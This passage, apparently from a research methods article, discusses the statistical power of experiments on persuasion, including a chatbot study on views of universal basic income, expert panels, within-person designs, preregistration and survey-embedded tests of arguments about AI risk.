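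Effects in a survey may also overstate what a campaign would achieve, because participants are paid for their attention. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot in their daily lives. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved users' views by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had used an ordinary chatbot, one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey moved views by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers put these effects at 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

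The effect was small partly because basic income never came up for 40% of the people whose chatbots had instructions to argue about it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was still only about 0.06 standard deviations among them (0.034 / 0.6). The chatbots mentioned basic income only in passing, and some of those mentions came weeks before the final survey.

### Finding enough researchers

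Researchers could keep a standing panel instead of recruiting thousands of strangers for every study. A reader of the 2022 pilot proposed a paid panel of machine learning researchers who would test messages and look for flaws in the arguments. Vael Gates replied that an informal version might already exist and that a panel did not feel like a major need, but would become more important as more people ran surveys without coordinating.

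The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that busy experts will join a long-running study. It began in 2025 with 76 computer scientists and 76 people from the AI industry, and is due to run for three years. Its eighth wave repeated a question from the first about AI's effect on society by 2040, so a panel can also track how long changes last. But even with all 152 technical members, a two-group experiment could detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, or 0.32 if members also answered the question before reading the message. Panel members also become unusually practised at thinking about AI, and each message they read could affect how they respond to the next.

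In a within-person design, every participant reads several texts in a random order. Comparing ratings from the same person removes the differences between generous and harsh raters. If a person's ratings of two texts correlate at 0.5, a study needs about 200 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 786 in separate groups. On the same assumption, the 2022 pilot, with 28 raters, could detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. This design is better for measuring liking than belief, because people still remember the first argument when they read the second.

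Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the results, though it does not increase power. With four texts there are six possible pairs, and about a 20% chance that at least one pair will differ significantly even if all the texts are equally good. Velez and colleagues call their small effect significant on a one-sided test, a test for movement in only one direction, but the 95% interval just touches zero. A one-sided test is fair if the researchers commit to it in advance.

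The reader who proposed the panel also suggested recording communicators' predictions before a test, to show whether the results surprised them. Gates did not think the pilot's results had surprised many people. If communicators can already predict which texts researchers will like, there is little reason to use scarce participants to test those texts.

Small teams could also pool their results. Reaching 393 readers per text would take about 18 studies the size of Field's. The studies would all have to use the same texts and questions, and publish their results whatever they found.

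Adding an experiment to an already large survey would be easier. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers assigned many of its questions at random. If half of its 2,778 participants had read a short argument and the other half a placebo, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.08 if participants had also answered the outcome question before reading. The text would have to come after the survey's regular questions to avoid affecting those answers, and participants would then give their p(doom) a second time.
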